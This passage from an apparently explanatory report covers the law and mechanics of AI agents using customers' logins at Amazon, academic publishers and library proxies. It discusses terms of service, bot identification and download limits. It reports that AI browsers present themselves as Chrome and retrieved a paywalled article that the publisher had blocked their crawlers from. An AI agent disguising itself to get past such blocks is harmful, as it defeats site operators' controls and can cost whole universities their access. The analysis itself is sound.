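Perplexity's main argument might not work in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function, intending to secure or enable access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant's own machine contacted the victim's, that anyone got past a security measure, or that the victim lost money. A company whose server tells a customer's browser to open a page has arguably caused a computer to perform a function.

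The next question would be whether the access was authorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and doesn't have consent from someone who is. The Act doesn't specify whether a customer can be entitled to control access to her own account. If only the service can, the British position is close to *Power Ventures*, and a letter like Amazon's would make it hard for a company to deny knowing that its access was unauthorised. A student who had never heard of the publisher's objection would have a good defence, because she commits the offence only if she knows that the access is unauthorised.

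EU law is more favourable to users. Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing a system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Access is without right if national law doesn't permit it, or if neither the owner nor another right holder "of the system or of part of it" has authorised it. An account holder could argue that she is such a right holder. The directive's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation but aren't binding, say that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability.

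The directive sets only a minimum, so member states can punish conduct it does not cover. Even under that minimum, the law could treat two agents that do the same job differently, because the offence requires infringing a security measure. An agent that logs in openly with the student's valid password has arguably not infringed one, but an agent that disguises itself to get past a block on bots is harder to defend.

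## Terms of service, and how services identify and block agents

A service can also rely on its contract with the account holder, whatever computer-misuse law allows. The Ninth Circuit left that option open in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and a month later Amazon used it against Muse, Meta's new AI agent.

### What account terms forbid

Many account agreements have clauses that catch agents even though nobody wrote them with agents in mind. Typically, the user promises to keep the password private, not to use bots or scrapers, and to answer for anything that happens under the account. Amazon has all of these, and has added rules for agents. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for somebody. An agent must:

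- name itself in every request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]";
- not imitate the speed or pattern of a person's typing and browsing, or solve the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from computers;
- answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is a human or a computer;
- not get around any measure Amazon uses to block or limit agents;
- stay away once Amazon has asked it to.

Amazon may also limit any agent "at our sole discretion", so even an agent that obeys every rule has no right to access the site. Older clauses exclude data-gathering robots and any collection of prices from the customer's licence to use the shop, so an agent that identifies itself and compares prices might still break the terms.

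Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes Amazon's terms as confining agents to the public parts of the site. The May 2025 version of the terms contains no general ban on agents in the non-public parts, though Amazon could impose one at its discretion.

Amazon revised its conditions on 14 August 2026 and kept the rules on agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). Customers accept the new version by continuing to use Amazon. In March, Amazon introduced similar rules for the software its sellers use.

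Amazon gives companies OAuth access to connect their purchasing systems to Amazon Business. These companies must justify each scope in writing and keep their credentials in a dedicated secrets manager. Amazon's consumer terms have no comparable arrangement for a shopper's own agent.

### Who is bound when an agent clicks "accept"

If the student's agent clicks "accept" on a publisher's new terms so that it can continue, those terms probably bind her under American law, even though she has never seen them.

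The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it at the time. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), including Washington, whose law governs most disputes over Amazon's terms. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the resulting agreement.

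These statutes remove an objection to the contract but don't make every click binding. The publisher must still show, using any relevant evidence, that the click was the student's act. That should be easy if she started the agent and gave it her login. It would be harder if someone had hijacked the agent, or if she had told it never to accept new terms, although the publisher couldn't have known about that instruction. Ordinary contract rules also apply, such as the requirement that a website give reasonable notice of its terms.

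UETA's drafters, working in the 1990s, had in mind programs that follow fixed rules. Their official commentary treats such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. It also anticipates programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves it to courts to adapt the law to them.

UETA sometimes lets a person cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for example if a shop's software gave her no chance to correct a mistyped quantity. The rule covers errors made by the individual, so it may not help the student if her own agent orders ten copies of a book instead of one. She would have to argue that the agent's error was her own.

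The August ruling in Perplexity's favour rested on a similar idea, that the agent is a tool that the customer uses. That view helps the agent's maker in a hacking case, but in a contract case it makes the customer responsible for what the agent agreed to.

### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is a blocked session or a suspended account. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts and cancel orders as it sees fit. The same conditions cover Prime Video, Amazon Music, Alexa and gift cards, so a customer who loses an account for using a shopping agent could lose access to those as well.

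Amazon could also claim damages. In American contract law, damages normally compensate for the loss a breach causes, and one shopper's agent costs Amazon very little. The award against hiQ was much larger, but it was for copying LinkedIn profiles as a business.

Since August, nearly all disputes between Amazon and its customers have gone to a private arbitrator instead of a court. PPC Land explains that the customer must first send a formal notice and negotiate for 60 days. Customers can still use small-claims courts but can't bring class actions, and an award in one customer's case doesn't affect anyone else's. If Amazon suspended a thousand customers for using the same agent, each would have a separate claim, though an administrator would batch similar claims if the customers' lawyers coordinated. Courts may therefore never rule publicly on whether a customer breaks the contract by using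 an agent.

The agent's maker may face a larger claim. Amazon's agent rules cover anyone who enables an agent or causes its deployment, but a contract binds only those who have agreed to it. Against a maker who hasn't, Amazon could allege interference with its contracts with customers. In California, where Amazon sued Perplexity, it would have to show that:

1. it had a valid contract with the customer;
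2. the maker knew about the contract;
3. the maker acted intentionally to bring about a breach or disruption, or knew that one was substantially certain to follow;
4. the breach or disruption happened;
5. Amazon suffered damage as a result.

A letter from Amazon's lawyers establishes the second element and goes a long way towards establishing the third. Damage is harder to prove. The Ninth Circuit judges weren't impressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, although they were applying the test for an injunction, which is different. Amazon's most concrete loss is probably in advertising, which brought in $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land points out that an agent can buy a product without displaying the sponsored listings. It is far from clear that a court would make a software company pay for advertisements that its customers didn't see.

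### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta released Muse, its personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It looks like a text-message thread and runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). People downloaded it more than 730,000 times in five days (Deutscher, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, 2026).

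Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking the agent. Customers who had sent Muse to shop saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The notice thus treated the customer as the party in breach of contract. Bishop (2026) first reported the notice in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

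Amazon's complaints, as Constantin collects them from several news reports, correspond roughly to clauses in its terms:

| Amazon's complaint | Closest rule in the Conditions of Use | Meta's position by 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| Muse entered the shop without Amazon's consent | Agents must stay away once Amazon asks | Declined to remove Amazon |
| Muse doesn't identify itself | Agents must name themselves in every request | No public reply |
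| Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials | Customers must keep their passwords confidential | Muse uses passwords without seeing them |
| Muse scrapes account data | No robots or similar tools for gathering data | No public reply |

Meta addressed password security in its launch announcement, twelve days before the block. *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each user's agent has its own isolated computer in the cloud, where a secure store holds the passwords. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. This setup is a form of credential broker and should make it much harder for a malicious web page to trick Muse into revealing a password.

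Amazon complained that Muse captures and stores credentials, and Meta's description confirms that it stores them. Keeping a password from the AI model does not necessarily keep it from the company that runs the model. Deutscher notes that Meta could in theory still access the data on users' machines. Meta was testing a version that would prevent this, for release later in the year, but it would not address Amazon's other complaints.

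Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food-delivery apps, which "respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Amazon had used almost the same words about Perplexity's Comet. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to its own customers and takes the orders itself, so the restaurant has good reason to want a say. Muse's user already has an Amazon account and wants help using it, which is closer to sending an assistant to the shop. But an assistant doesn't usually work for hundreds of thousands of other customers too, or keep all their passwords with one employer. Amazon complained of "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", a phrase Deutscher takes from Bishop's report.

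TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in late September that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon may have legal claims against Meta beyond breach of contract, because Meta's agent, Muse, runs on Meta's machines with stored passwords, and the August ruling on Comet didn't cover that design.

### Why an AI browser looks like Chrome

Comet and OpenAI's Atlas use the same underlying code as Google Chrome, so the label they send with each request, the user-agent string, looks like Chrome's. They also send the user's session cookie from the user's own network address. Amazon (2025) demanded in its letter that Perplexity "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", though a browser built from Chrome's code sends a Chrome-like label by default.

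Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) reports that the AI browsers Atlas and Comet both retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word, subscriber-only *MIT Technology Review* article when two researchers asked for it. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity chatbots refused the same request because the magazine had blocked their crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically.

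The agent could read the article partly because of its disguise and partly because the magazine's server sends the full text to every visitor. A pop-up covers the text, which hides it from a person but not from software that reads the page. The *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg don't send the full text until the reader logs in. This stops an agent without a login, but an agent in a subscriber's browser can read whatever the subscriber can.

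Websites have traditionally managed crawlers with robots.txt, a public file that lists which pages each crawler may visit. In August 2025, Amazon added six more AI-related crawlers to those its file disallows, including ones from Meta and Google, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). The file did not keep out Meta's Muse a year later. A robots.txt rule can cover all crawlers, but a rule aimed at one program has to name it. Manic observes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) that Muse had no name to list. Crawlers can also ignore the file, because it is only a request.

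Many companies also think robots.txt shouldn't apply when a person has asked for a page. Amazon, for example, has a program called Amzn-User that fetches live web pages to answer customers' questions, including through Alexa. Amazon warns that because a user can trigger these visits, the program "may not follow all robots.txt directives". Amzn-User identifies itself by name and uses published network addresses, so a website that objects can block it. Amazon is therefore consistent about identification, but it gives its own program more freedom to ignore a website's stated wishes than it allows Muse.

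When agents aren't labelled, a service has to guess which visitors are agents from signs such as typing speed or a data centre's network address. An agent running in the cloud is usually easier to spot this way than one on a customer's laptop. Wrong guesses lock out real customers, including people who use unusual software because of a disability.

### How an agent could sign its requests

Amazon's required label is easy to forge, since any program can send the text "Agent/Muse". Web Bot Auth, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has promoted, replaces the label with a cryptographic signature. It works like this:

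1. The agent's maker creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few details, including the name of the site it is visiting and a time limit. It attaches the signature and says where to find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows whose agent it is dealing with and can admit it, slow it down or turn it away.

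A thief who copied a signature couldn't use it on another site or after the time limit.

Web Bot Auth prevents a scraper from posing as Muse. However, Muse could still pass as a person by leaving its requests unsigned, because they would then look like they came from Chrome. From a signed request, a publisher would learn which company's agent sent it, but not whether the student had authorised it or what she had asked for. The agent would also need a delegated token to show those things.

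The method suits agents that run in the cloud, where the maker controls the key. If every copy of a downloaded browser contained the same private key, somebody would soon extract it. The maker could give each copy its own key or sign requests on its servers. Signing on its servers would involve the maker more directly in the customer's visit, and its lawyers might well advise against that after the August ruling.

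Some companies already identify their agents. Google added Google-Agent, the name it uses for browsing at a user's request, to its official crawler list in March 2026. Under its terms, Amazon still asks only for the text label.

### Who wants agents to declare themselves

Digital Content Next, a trade group for news publishers, supported Amazon's position on identification in a court brief listed by PPC Land. Publishers can't charge for, limit or count agents' visits if they can't tell them from readers' visits. Identification also matters for security. If a customer's account suddenly starts making fifty requests a minute, a bank would want to know whether they come from the customer's agent or a thief.

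The main objection to labelling agents is that a service can use the label to discriminate. Amazon has its own shopping agent, and eBay has banned outside shopping agents while planning its own AI, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* (2026). A shop would want to identify and block an agent that finds cheaper prices elsewhere. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying, and the Ninth Circuit wrote that banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

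McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) make the broader case in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, written on behalf of EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations. They warn that a website with power over its visitors' software could forbid password managers and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked. The brief concerns liability under hacking law and doesn't oppose labels themselves, but the same worry applies to any rule that lets a service block software it has identified.

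Some research also depends on websites not knowing who is visiting them. McSherry and colleagues describe how journalists at ProPublica wrote a program that posed as an ordinary Amazon shopper, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If either program had identified itself, the company could have shown it different results or blocked it. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, that raises the same concern about journalism and research.

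Requiring an agent to identify itself seems reasonable when it is logged in to someone's account, because the service already knows the customer and has to deal with any fraud. The requirement is much harder to justify on public pages, where people have never had to say who they are. Amazon's version is a problem because it also gives Amazon an unlimited right to refuse agents that identify themselves. As long as honest agents are the easiest to block, makers have a strong reason to keep disguising their agents as Chrome browsers.

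### When the service is an AI company

AI companies have also faced this problem as service providers. In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside coding agents, such as OpenCode, that logged in with customers' Claude subscriptions while presenting themselves as Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent. In February, Anthropic stated in its documentation that subscription logins were only for Claude Code and Claude.ai, and that using them in other products broke the consumer terms. Developers of other software were supposed to use an API key.

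Subscriptions and API access differ mainly in pricing. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while API customers pay for what they use, so an agent that runs all night on a subscription can cost the provider far more than the subscriber pays.

The subscribers were in much the same position as Muse's users. They had paid for their accounts and chosen the software, and their logins worked. Anthropic objected, as Amazon does, to outside software that used a customer's login and hid its identity. But Anthropic offered developers another, more expensive form of access, while Amazon's consumer terms include no such alternative for Meta.

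A user who connects a subscription to an outside agent risks losing access in the middle of a job, even if the agent's developer invites her to log in on its setup page. Anthropic, like Amazon, can revise its terms, so she should check the current ones rather than rely on those from early 2026.

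## Library proxies, publisher keys and connectors for research agents

When Amazon objects to an agent, it can suspend the customer whose account the agent used. A journal publisher often can't suspend an individual reader, because its contract is with a university and it may not know who is reading. If one student's agent downloads too much, the publisher may cut off access for the whole university.

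### How subscribed articles reach a reader at home

Publishers have traditionally recognised subscribers by network address. A university registers its addresses with the publisher, whose server then sends the full text to any computer using one of them, so a reader on campus doesn't need to log in to the journal. At home, her computer has an address the publisher doesn't recognise, so the publisher refuses access, as OCLC's *About EZproxy* explains.

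The most popular library proxy is EZproxy, made by the library cooperative OCLC. OCLC's *EZproxy technical details* describes how it works. A student logs in to the proxy with her university account and receives a session cookie. At each later request, the proxy checks the cookie, fetches the page from the publisher and rewrites its links so that her next click also goes through the proxy. The cookie works for every site listed in the library's proxy settings, so an agent given the cookie for one publisher can use it with all the others.

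A library proxy identifies a reader by her login, but the publisher sees the proxy's address, which she shares with every other remote reader at the university. Green's *A patron got temporarily blocked on the library website* explains that if a publisher becomes suspicious of one reader and blocks that address, nobody at Duke University can open the journal through the proxy. Duke's proxy therefore suspends heavy users before a publisher reacts. Eastern Michigan University warns that publishers who notice excessive downloading cut off the library immediately, and the library then has to find out who was responsible.

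Some universities are replacing their proxies with federated login. The student goes straight to the publisher's site, picks her university from a list and logs in on the university's own page, and the university confirms to the publisher that she is a member. NYU Libraries' *Scheduled Maintenance* (2026) records a move from EZproxy to OpenAthens, a federated login service, in January and early February. According to Countway Library's *Remote Access Update*, Harvard planned to retire EZproxy on 31 May 2026, after which the old links would return an error. Georgetown planned to finish its move in the summer. Georgetown University Library's *OpenAthens* gives as one reason that some publishers are moving away from recognizing users by IP address.

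This limits what an agent can do with a copied cookie, because a cookie from one publisher's site doesn't open another's. It makes less difference to an agent that works in the student's own browser. Georgetown notes that a reader may need to log in only once for many sites, so that agent may be able to move between them without asking the student.

Federated login also makes it easier for a publisher to block one reader without blocking the rest, but publishers don't always do so. In March 2026, the library of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen reported excessive downloading through CARSI, the federated login that Chinese universities use. The library's *Warning on Violations of Electronic Resource Access via CARSI Accounts* (2026) says some cases led database vendors to suspend off-campus access for the entire university.

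### How Claude Science looks for a paper

The software in the student's example is Claude Science, Anthropic's app for researchers. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, it first searches for free copies through Unpaywall, Semantic Scholar and PubMed Central, and tries full-text links from Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly articles. If those fail, it tries the student's publisher keys, then her proxy, and then the publisher's own page.

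The Crossref step is new since June. In the June version, Anthropic lists a Springer Nature key, the Elsevier key and the proxy cookie. Keys for Semantic Scholar and for PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, only speed up the search. The proxy route relies on an EZproxy address and cookie, so it may stop working at universities that retire EZproxy.

The software saves the files it retrieves to the session and doesn't scrape articles from paywalled web pages. Users can enter any of the credentials and leave out the rest. This choice matters because the software tries the next route when one fails. If the student enters both a publisher key and her proxy cookie, the software automatically tries the proxy for any paper the API can't supply. If her library's licence allows automated downloading only through the API, as in the earlier example, she should leave the proxy fields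 empty.

Claude skips the Unpaywall lookup if she declines to share the contact email that the service requests. It may then miss some free copies and use her subscriptions for papers that anyone could have downloaded.

When Claude uses a library proxy, its requests go to the university's proxy server first, so whether the publisher learns that Claude sent them depends on what that server forwards.

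### How quickly an agent reaches the limit

Duke University Libraries temporarily block an account that downloads more than 500 MB within 30 minutes. If each article is 2 MB and the student's agent fetches one per second through Duke's proxy, it reaches the limit after 250 articles, in four minutes and ten seconds. Her 400 papers would total 800 MB.

Other libraries set very different download limits. McDermott Library's *What is the download limit for Library-provided electronic resources?* gives the limit for the University of Texas at Dallas. Wade answers the same question for Fort Hays State University in Kansas, and Coogan answers it for the University of Maryland Global Campus.

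| University | Limit | Articles at 2 MB each | Time at one a second | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hays State | 100 MB in 2 hours | 50 | 50 seconds | Account frozen for 2 hours |
| Texas at Dallas | 150 MB in 30 minutes | 75 | 1 minute 15 seconds | Account suspended for 2 hours |
| Duke | 500 MB in 30 minutes | 250 | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Account temporarily blocked |
| Maryland Global Campus | 2 GB in 60 minutes | 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | Account suspended until the library clears it |

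The same job would stop within a minute at Fort Hays State and finish without interruption at Maryland Global Campus. The Maryland figure matches the EZproxy default in OCLC's *Security rules configuration*. The default rules also flag anyone who downloads more than 50 PDF files in five minutes, though that rule appears only to log the activity. OCLC developed the rules with database vendors to reflect "normal usage", and libraries can adjust them.

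A real job might take more or less time to reach the limit. If Claude found free copies of half of the 400 papers, the other half would come to 400 MB and stay below Duke's limit. But Claude's pace of one request a second applies to each provider separately, so if it fetched papers from four publishers at once through the same proxy, it could reach Duke's limit in about a minute. Splitting the work among sub-agents wouldn't avoid the limit, because OCLC says EZproxy can apply a usage limit to a username across all of its sessions.

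EZproxy's default rules also log a user who connects from more than two countries in a day and block one who connects from more than four. An agent in the cloud may connect from a data centre abroad, so a travelling student who uses one could be logged without downloading anything unusual.

Publishers have their own limits, which may be much lower. University of Sydney Library's *Blocked or suspended users* explains that these limits vary and that publishers often describe them only as "reasonable" or "fair" usage. Kyoto University Library Network's *Electronic Journal "Excessive Access" Recent Case* (2018) describes two cases that publishers judged excessive. In one, somebody accessed a journal more than 25 times in five minutes, which Claude could do in under half a minute. The other involved about 450 accesses in two and a half hours, or one every 20 seconds. An agent slow enough to satisfy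 Duke's proxy could therefore still exceed a publisher's limit. These cases are eight years old, and other publishers may be more tolerant.

An agent that downloads slowly may still break the rules. Duke doesn't allow "robots or intelligent agents" to make systematic, bulk or automatic downloads at any speed. UC Davis Library's *Electronic Resources Use Policy* lists AI agents, robots and scrapers among the tools whose use to download content may lead a publisher to act. The policy sets no minimum number of articles, so downloading even one might be enough.

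### Who loses access

The mildest penalty is a short suspension of one person's library account. At Duke the first suspension normally lasts 30 minutes, but according to Green, a reader who goes far enough over the limit stays blocked until a librarian reviews the case. An agent working overnight could therefore have to stop until the library opens.

UC Davis warns that a publisher may block an individual, cut off the entire campus or take legal action. The University of Arizona Libraries add that the university could face a costly lawsuit and the user could be personally liable for damages. They also treat bulk downloading by "robots or intelligent agents" as grounds for immediately suspending a reader. These warnings describe possible consequences, and libraries write them partly to deter people.

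Publishers sometimes penalise a whole university. On 23 October 2025, the news database Factiva limited readers at the University of British Columbia to downloading one article at a time. UBC Library's *Factiva* (2025) reports that the company had found several sessions in which someone downloaded more than 10,000 articles, when the licence allowed 100 per session. The restriction lasted eight weeks. In August 2026, National Chung Hsing University in Taiwan told its readers that Elsevier had complained of excessive downloading and might suspend the entire school's access, according to NCHU Library's *'Excessive downloading' will lead to a suspension of eResources access!* (2026).

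None of these universities named an AI agent as the cause, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of a university losing access because of an agent. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the proxy's log would show the reader's name, and a librarian would have to ask what software the reader was running. But people downloaded too much long before agents existed, so a large download in 2026 wasn't necessarily made by an agent.

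The closest precedent is probably reference-management software, which researchers use to organise papers. Kyoto's 2018 notice describes a student whose program could download articles automatically. He knew the university prohibited systematic downloading and thought he wasn't using the function, but it was running. Kyoto advised readers not to store their university login in these programs.

Ordinary software and accidents can still trigger a publisher's monitoring system. Kyoto University Library Network's *Conditions of Use and Licensing Restrictions for E-Resource* (2026) tells readers to turn off automatic PDF downloads in several reference managers, as well as the browser feature that loads pages in advance. It also describes a book that fell on a keyboard and held down the refresh key, which produced hundreds of accesses in a few minutes. The monitoring system reacts to the number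 of requests, whatever their cause, so it would react in the same way if a student's agent misunderstood her and sent too many.

### Connectors

A connector lets an agent search for or retrieve papers without a copy of the user's library cookie. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol. Connectors differ in whether they give the agent an article or only a link to one, and in how they determine what the user is allowed to read.

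LibKey, made by the library-software company Third Iron, supplies links to the articles Claude cites. It shows whether each article is available and flags retractions and expressions of concern. It also checks for identifiers that Claude has made up and prompts Claude to look again. Third Iron's *Claude Enterprise and LibKey MCP (Beta)* explains that an administrator requests a server address from the company and adds it to the organisation's Claude settings, after which LibKey works for every user.

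The link doesn't give the agent any new rights. The student still has to open it and show that she belongs to a subscribing university, as with a link in the library catalogue. The agent finds the papers and a person decides which to download, which is a sensible division of labour. That division ends if she lets an agent open the links in her logged-in browser.

Third Iron also suggests a standing instruction telling Claude to look up citations silently and not to describe its attempts to correct identifiers. The results are tidier, but the student won't learn when Claude's first identifier for a paper was wrong, which someone writing a literature review might want to know.

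According to Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*, an organisation can add Wiley's Scholar Gateway connector for its team, and an individual user connects it by logging in to a Wiley account. The agent can then retrieve only what Wiley makes available to that account through the connector. The login gives the agent no access to Elsevier's journals or anything else behind the library proxy, so a mistake is likely to affect only the student's dealings with Wiley.

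Scite is a research service that shows how later papers have cited an article. COUNTER's *Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (2026), a guide from the organisation that sets the standard for library usage statistics, classes it as a third party, meaning that it uses publishers' content to provide its own service. Logging in to such a service doesn't automatically give the student access through her university's subscriptions. Unless the service can check those subscriptions, it can offer only free content and content that publishers have licensed to it.

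With the Elsevier route in Claude Science, a student uses her own API key and pastes in an institutional token that connects her requests to the university's subscription. The university therefore has an interest in where she stores the token. A connector that checks entitlement on the publisher's side, as Wiley's appears to, leaves her with fewer credentials to protect.

### How publishers count an agent's reading

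Publishers compile reports under COUNTER's Code of Practice that show libraries how much their readers use a journal. The current version, Release 5.1.1, took effect on 30 June 2026. COUNTER (2026) says the data should help libraries "demonstrate the value" of what they buy.

The Code is meant to measure use by people. COUNTER's *7.8 Internet Robots and Crawlers* requires publishers to exclude requests whose user-agent string matches a list of known bots, along with any other bots they can identify. It only recommends excluding activity by autonomous systems "without immediate human oversight or control", because such activity is hard to define. The student's job, for example, is hard to classify because she asked for the 400 papers but was asleep when her agent requested most of them.

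In April 2026, COUNTER introduced a category called "Agent" for content that an AI system accesses, alongside "Regular" for typical readers and "TDM" for text and data mining. In a consultation, 97.5% of respondents saw value in the idea, although COUNTER (2026) noted that they also wanted a very precise definition of an agent.

The new statistics count chunks, which are passages of usually 100 to 300 words. An "investigation" means that the AI system used a chunk of an article, or information about the article, in its answer. A "request" means that it also had access to the full text. In COUNTER's example, an AI system uses seven chunks from one journal article to answer a question. The publisher should report:

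- seven total AI investigations and one unique AI investigation;
- seven total AI requests and one unique AI request.

The unique figures therefore count the article once, while the totals count passages. If a librarian compared total AI requests with ordinary downloads, the AI's use in this example would look seven times as large as a person's.

COUNTER excludes chunks that the system examined but didn't use in its final answer. If a publisher's own AI assistant looked through 400 papers and used 60, the report should show 60 unique requests. This count is a better measure of use than downloads, but it requires the publisher to know what went into the answer. When an outside agent downloads 400 PDFs to a student's laptop, the publisher can't know which ones she cited.

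Publishers don't have to offer the AI figures, and a library receives them only if it asks for them specifically. The figures never appear in the Standard Views, COUNTER's preset versions of its reports, and COUNTER's formal audits don't cover them. Publishers can run the reports through a free validator, but a correctly formatted report could still put agents in the wrong category.

Few libraries are likely to have these figures yet. Mellins-Cohen, who runs COUNTER, wrote in *Measuring Usage in the Age of AI* that publishers were unlikely to implement them much before the end of 2026. Mellins-Cohen added that the first guidelines mainly cover AI tools on publishers' own platforms and that a second phase would cover outside tools.

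### Would the agent count as the student?

COUNTER reports give totals for an institution and don't name readers, so the question is whether an agent's downloads would count as human reading at the student's university. That depends on how the agent fetches them:

| How the agent gets the article | Likely treatment in the usage report |
|---|---|
| Through the student's browser, with a label that looks like Chrome's | Regular, the same as a person |
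| Through the proxy, with a label the publisher recognises as an AI system's | Left out of the regular figures; counted under Agent if the publisher offers that category |
| Through an API for text and data mining | TDM |
| Through an AI assistant on the publisher's platform | Agent, if the publisher offers it |

An agent that uses her cookie in an ordinary browser would therefore probably count as her. The publisher might notice the agent's speed, but speed is an unreliable sign, as the case of Kyoto's human readers shows.

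In July, COUNTER published a longer list of bots that includes all kinds of AI crawlers. COUNTER (2026) says publishers can use the list either to exclude AI usage from their reports or to help identify it for the new category. Publishers' reports may therefore omit an agent that identifies itself or signs its requests, while an agent that looks like Chrome adds to the university's reading figures.

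### Why the count matters at renewal

When deciding whether to renew a subscription, librarians often divide its price by the number of downloads. Suppose a package costs $40,000 a year and readers download 10,000 articles, which works out to $4 per download. Twenty-five doctoral students account for 2,500 of those downloads, at 100 articles each. The next year, the students leave the downloading to agents, which fetch 400 articles for each student.

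If the agents count as people, the total rises to 17,500 and the cost per download falls to $2.29. If the publisher excludes them, the total falls to 7,500 and the cost rises to $5.33. The students behave the same way in both cases, but the package looks like a bargain at $2.29, while the library might cancel it at $5.33. A publisher could also use the higher total to argue for a higher price.

Something like the second case may already be happening. Mellins-Cohen reports that libraries saw a noticeable fall in human usage from 2024 to 2025, while publishers saw large spikes in raw traffic. The fall seemed larger at libraries that had licensed AI tools than at those that still encouraged people to use the journals directly. Mellins-Cohen gives no figures for this, and libraries that buy AI tools may differ from the others in many ways. But the pattern is consistent with readers getting answers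 from an AI system instead of opening the article.

To count agent use better, a library could check its proxy's logs for readers who probably use agents, since few people download an article every second. But this would mean examining what individuals read, and Mellins-Cohen lists keeping readers' behaviour separate from usage reports among the things COUNTER is meant to protect. A library facing a renewal in early 2027 can ask the publisher for its Agent figures and, if there are none, ask whether the publisher removes AI traffic from its regular figures. Without that answer, the library couldn't tell whether a fall in downloads meant that researchers had lost interest in a journal or that their agents were reading it for them.

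## What publisher licences and copyright law let an agent do

Even if a publisher counts the student's agent as a human reader, the library's licence may not let the agent do everything a human reader does. Licences often have separate rules for fetching a paper, sending its text to the company that runs the AI model, keeping a copy, training a model on it, and publishing the results. An agent can do the first three within seconds, and the student may think of all three as "reading".

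She is unlikely to know the rules, because they differ between publishers and there are many contracts. *Contractual Override* (Hansen, Xu and Samberg, 2025) reports that the licensing librarian at UC Berkeley reviews about 125 new agreements a year, plus hundreds of renewals.

### User, tool or third party

Publisher licences give access to "authorised users". The model licence from CRL (2025), a consortium of research libraries, lists students, employees, independent contractors, other people with a valid university ID, and visitors who are physically in the library. The terms in Times Higher Education's *Institutional Content Services* (2026) list similar groups. Neither list includes software, so an agent can't be an authorised user. However, a student is understood to comply with the licence when she opens an article in a web browser, which isn't an authorised user either. CRL's licence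 lets users make temporary local copies with a browser "or other software". An agent that runs on a student's laptop and works only for her fits that wording as her tool.

The AI model usually runs on a company's servers, so the company, a separate legal person, receives the text. Its nearest human equivalent is probably a contractor. A licence on Contracts Finder, the British government's website for public contracts, lets contractors use the material only for the customer's benefit. By analogy, a company that uses a paper only to answer a student's question resembles a contractor, while one that also trains its next model on the paper resembles a third party using it for its own benefit. The analogy is imperfect because the clause covers contractors of the organisation that signed the licence, whereas the student pays for her AI subscription herself.

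Licences also rely on somebody checking who is reading. Cambridge University Press's licence for 2026–2028, published by the French library consortium Couperin, refers to users whose identities the library authenticates at login "and periodically thereafter". The periodic check is difficult when an agent works overnight with a copied session cookie.

Some licences already name particular kinds of AI software. Wolters Kluwer's *Unfair licensing practices* (2025) quotes a database licence that prohibits browsers with built-in or connected AI functions. Under a literal reading, a student who opens that database in Comet breaks the licence before asking the agent to do anything. The word "agents" in a licence can be misleading because it may have its older legal meaning of people or firms that act on someone's behalf. IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals, uses it in this sense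 when it requires Irish universities to stop their "employees, agents, and any third party" from training AI on its content.

### Fetching the papers

CRL's model licence is about as generous as a library could hope for. It allows any use consistent with US copyright law, permits text and data mining (TDM) for research, and requires the publisher to supply copies for mining on request at no extra charge. Under such a licence, the student could ask the publisher for the 400 papers, so her agent wouldn't need to download them one by one.

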